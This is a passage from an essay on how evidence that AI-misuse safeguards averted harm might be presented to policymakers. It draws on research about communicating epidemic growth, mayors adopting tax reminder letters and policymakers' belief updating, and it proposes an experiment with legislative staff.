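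If it can support the claim, an AI company might do better to say that a filter delayed criminals' access to a capability by eight months than to announce a total of attacks averted. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) tested how well people judge the benefits of slowing an epidemic. People tended to underestimate the benefits badly when they saw daily growth rates and did better when they saw how long cases took to double. They also understood the time a measure would gain better than the number of infections it would avoid.

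Officials can respond to evidence about what works. In an experiment with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021) told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But the letters were cheap and a mayor could see the revenue arrive, while a safeguard against AI misuse may be expensive and have no visible result.

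In *How do policymakers update their beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers gave more weight to good news about a programme than to bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. If officials treat AI records the same way, they may too readily accept an inflated estimate of averted harm and ignore the wide range around it. Defenders of safeguards might welcome this at first, but it would damage their case when a sceptic published the range.

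No published experiment seems to have shown policymakers a record of averted AI harm and measured whether they trusted the people who had warned them. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could tell legislators' staff about a warning after which no disaster occurred, then give a random half of them results from tests run with the safeguard on and off. They would ask both groups whether they would keep paying for the safeguard and listen to the same adviser again. A third group should see a record that counts against the warning, like Hong's, to test whether admitting a mistake gains an adviser more trust than it loses.
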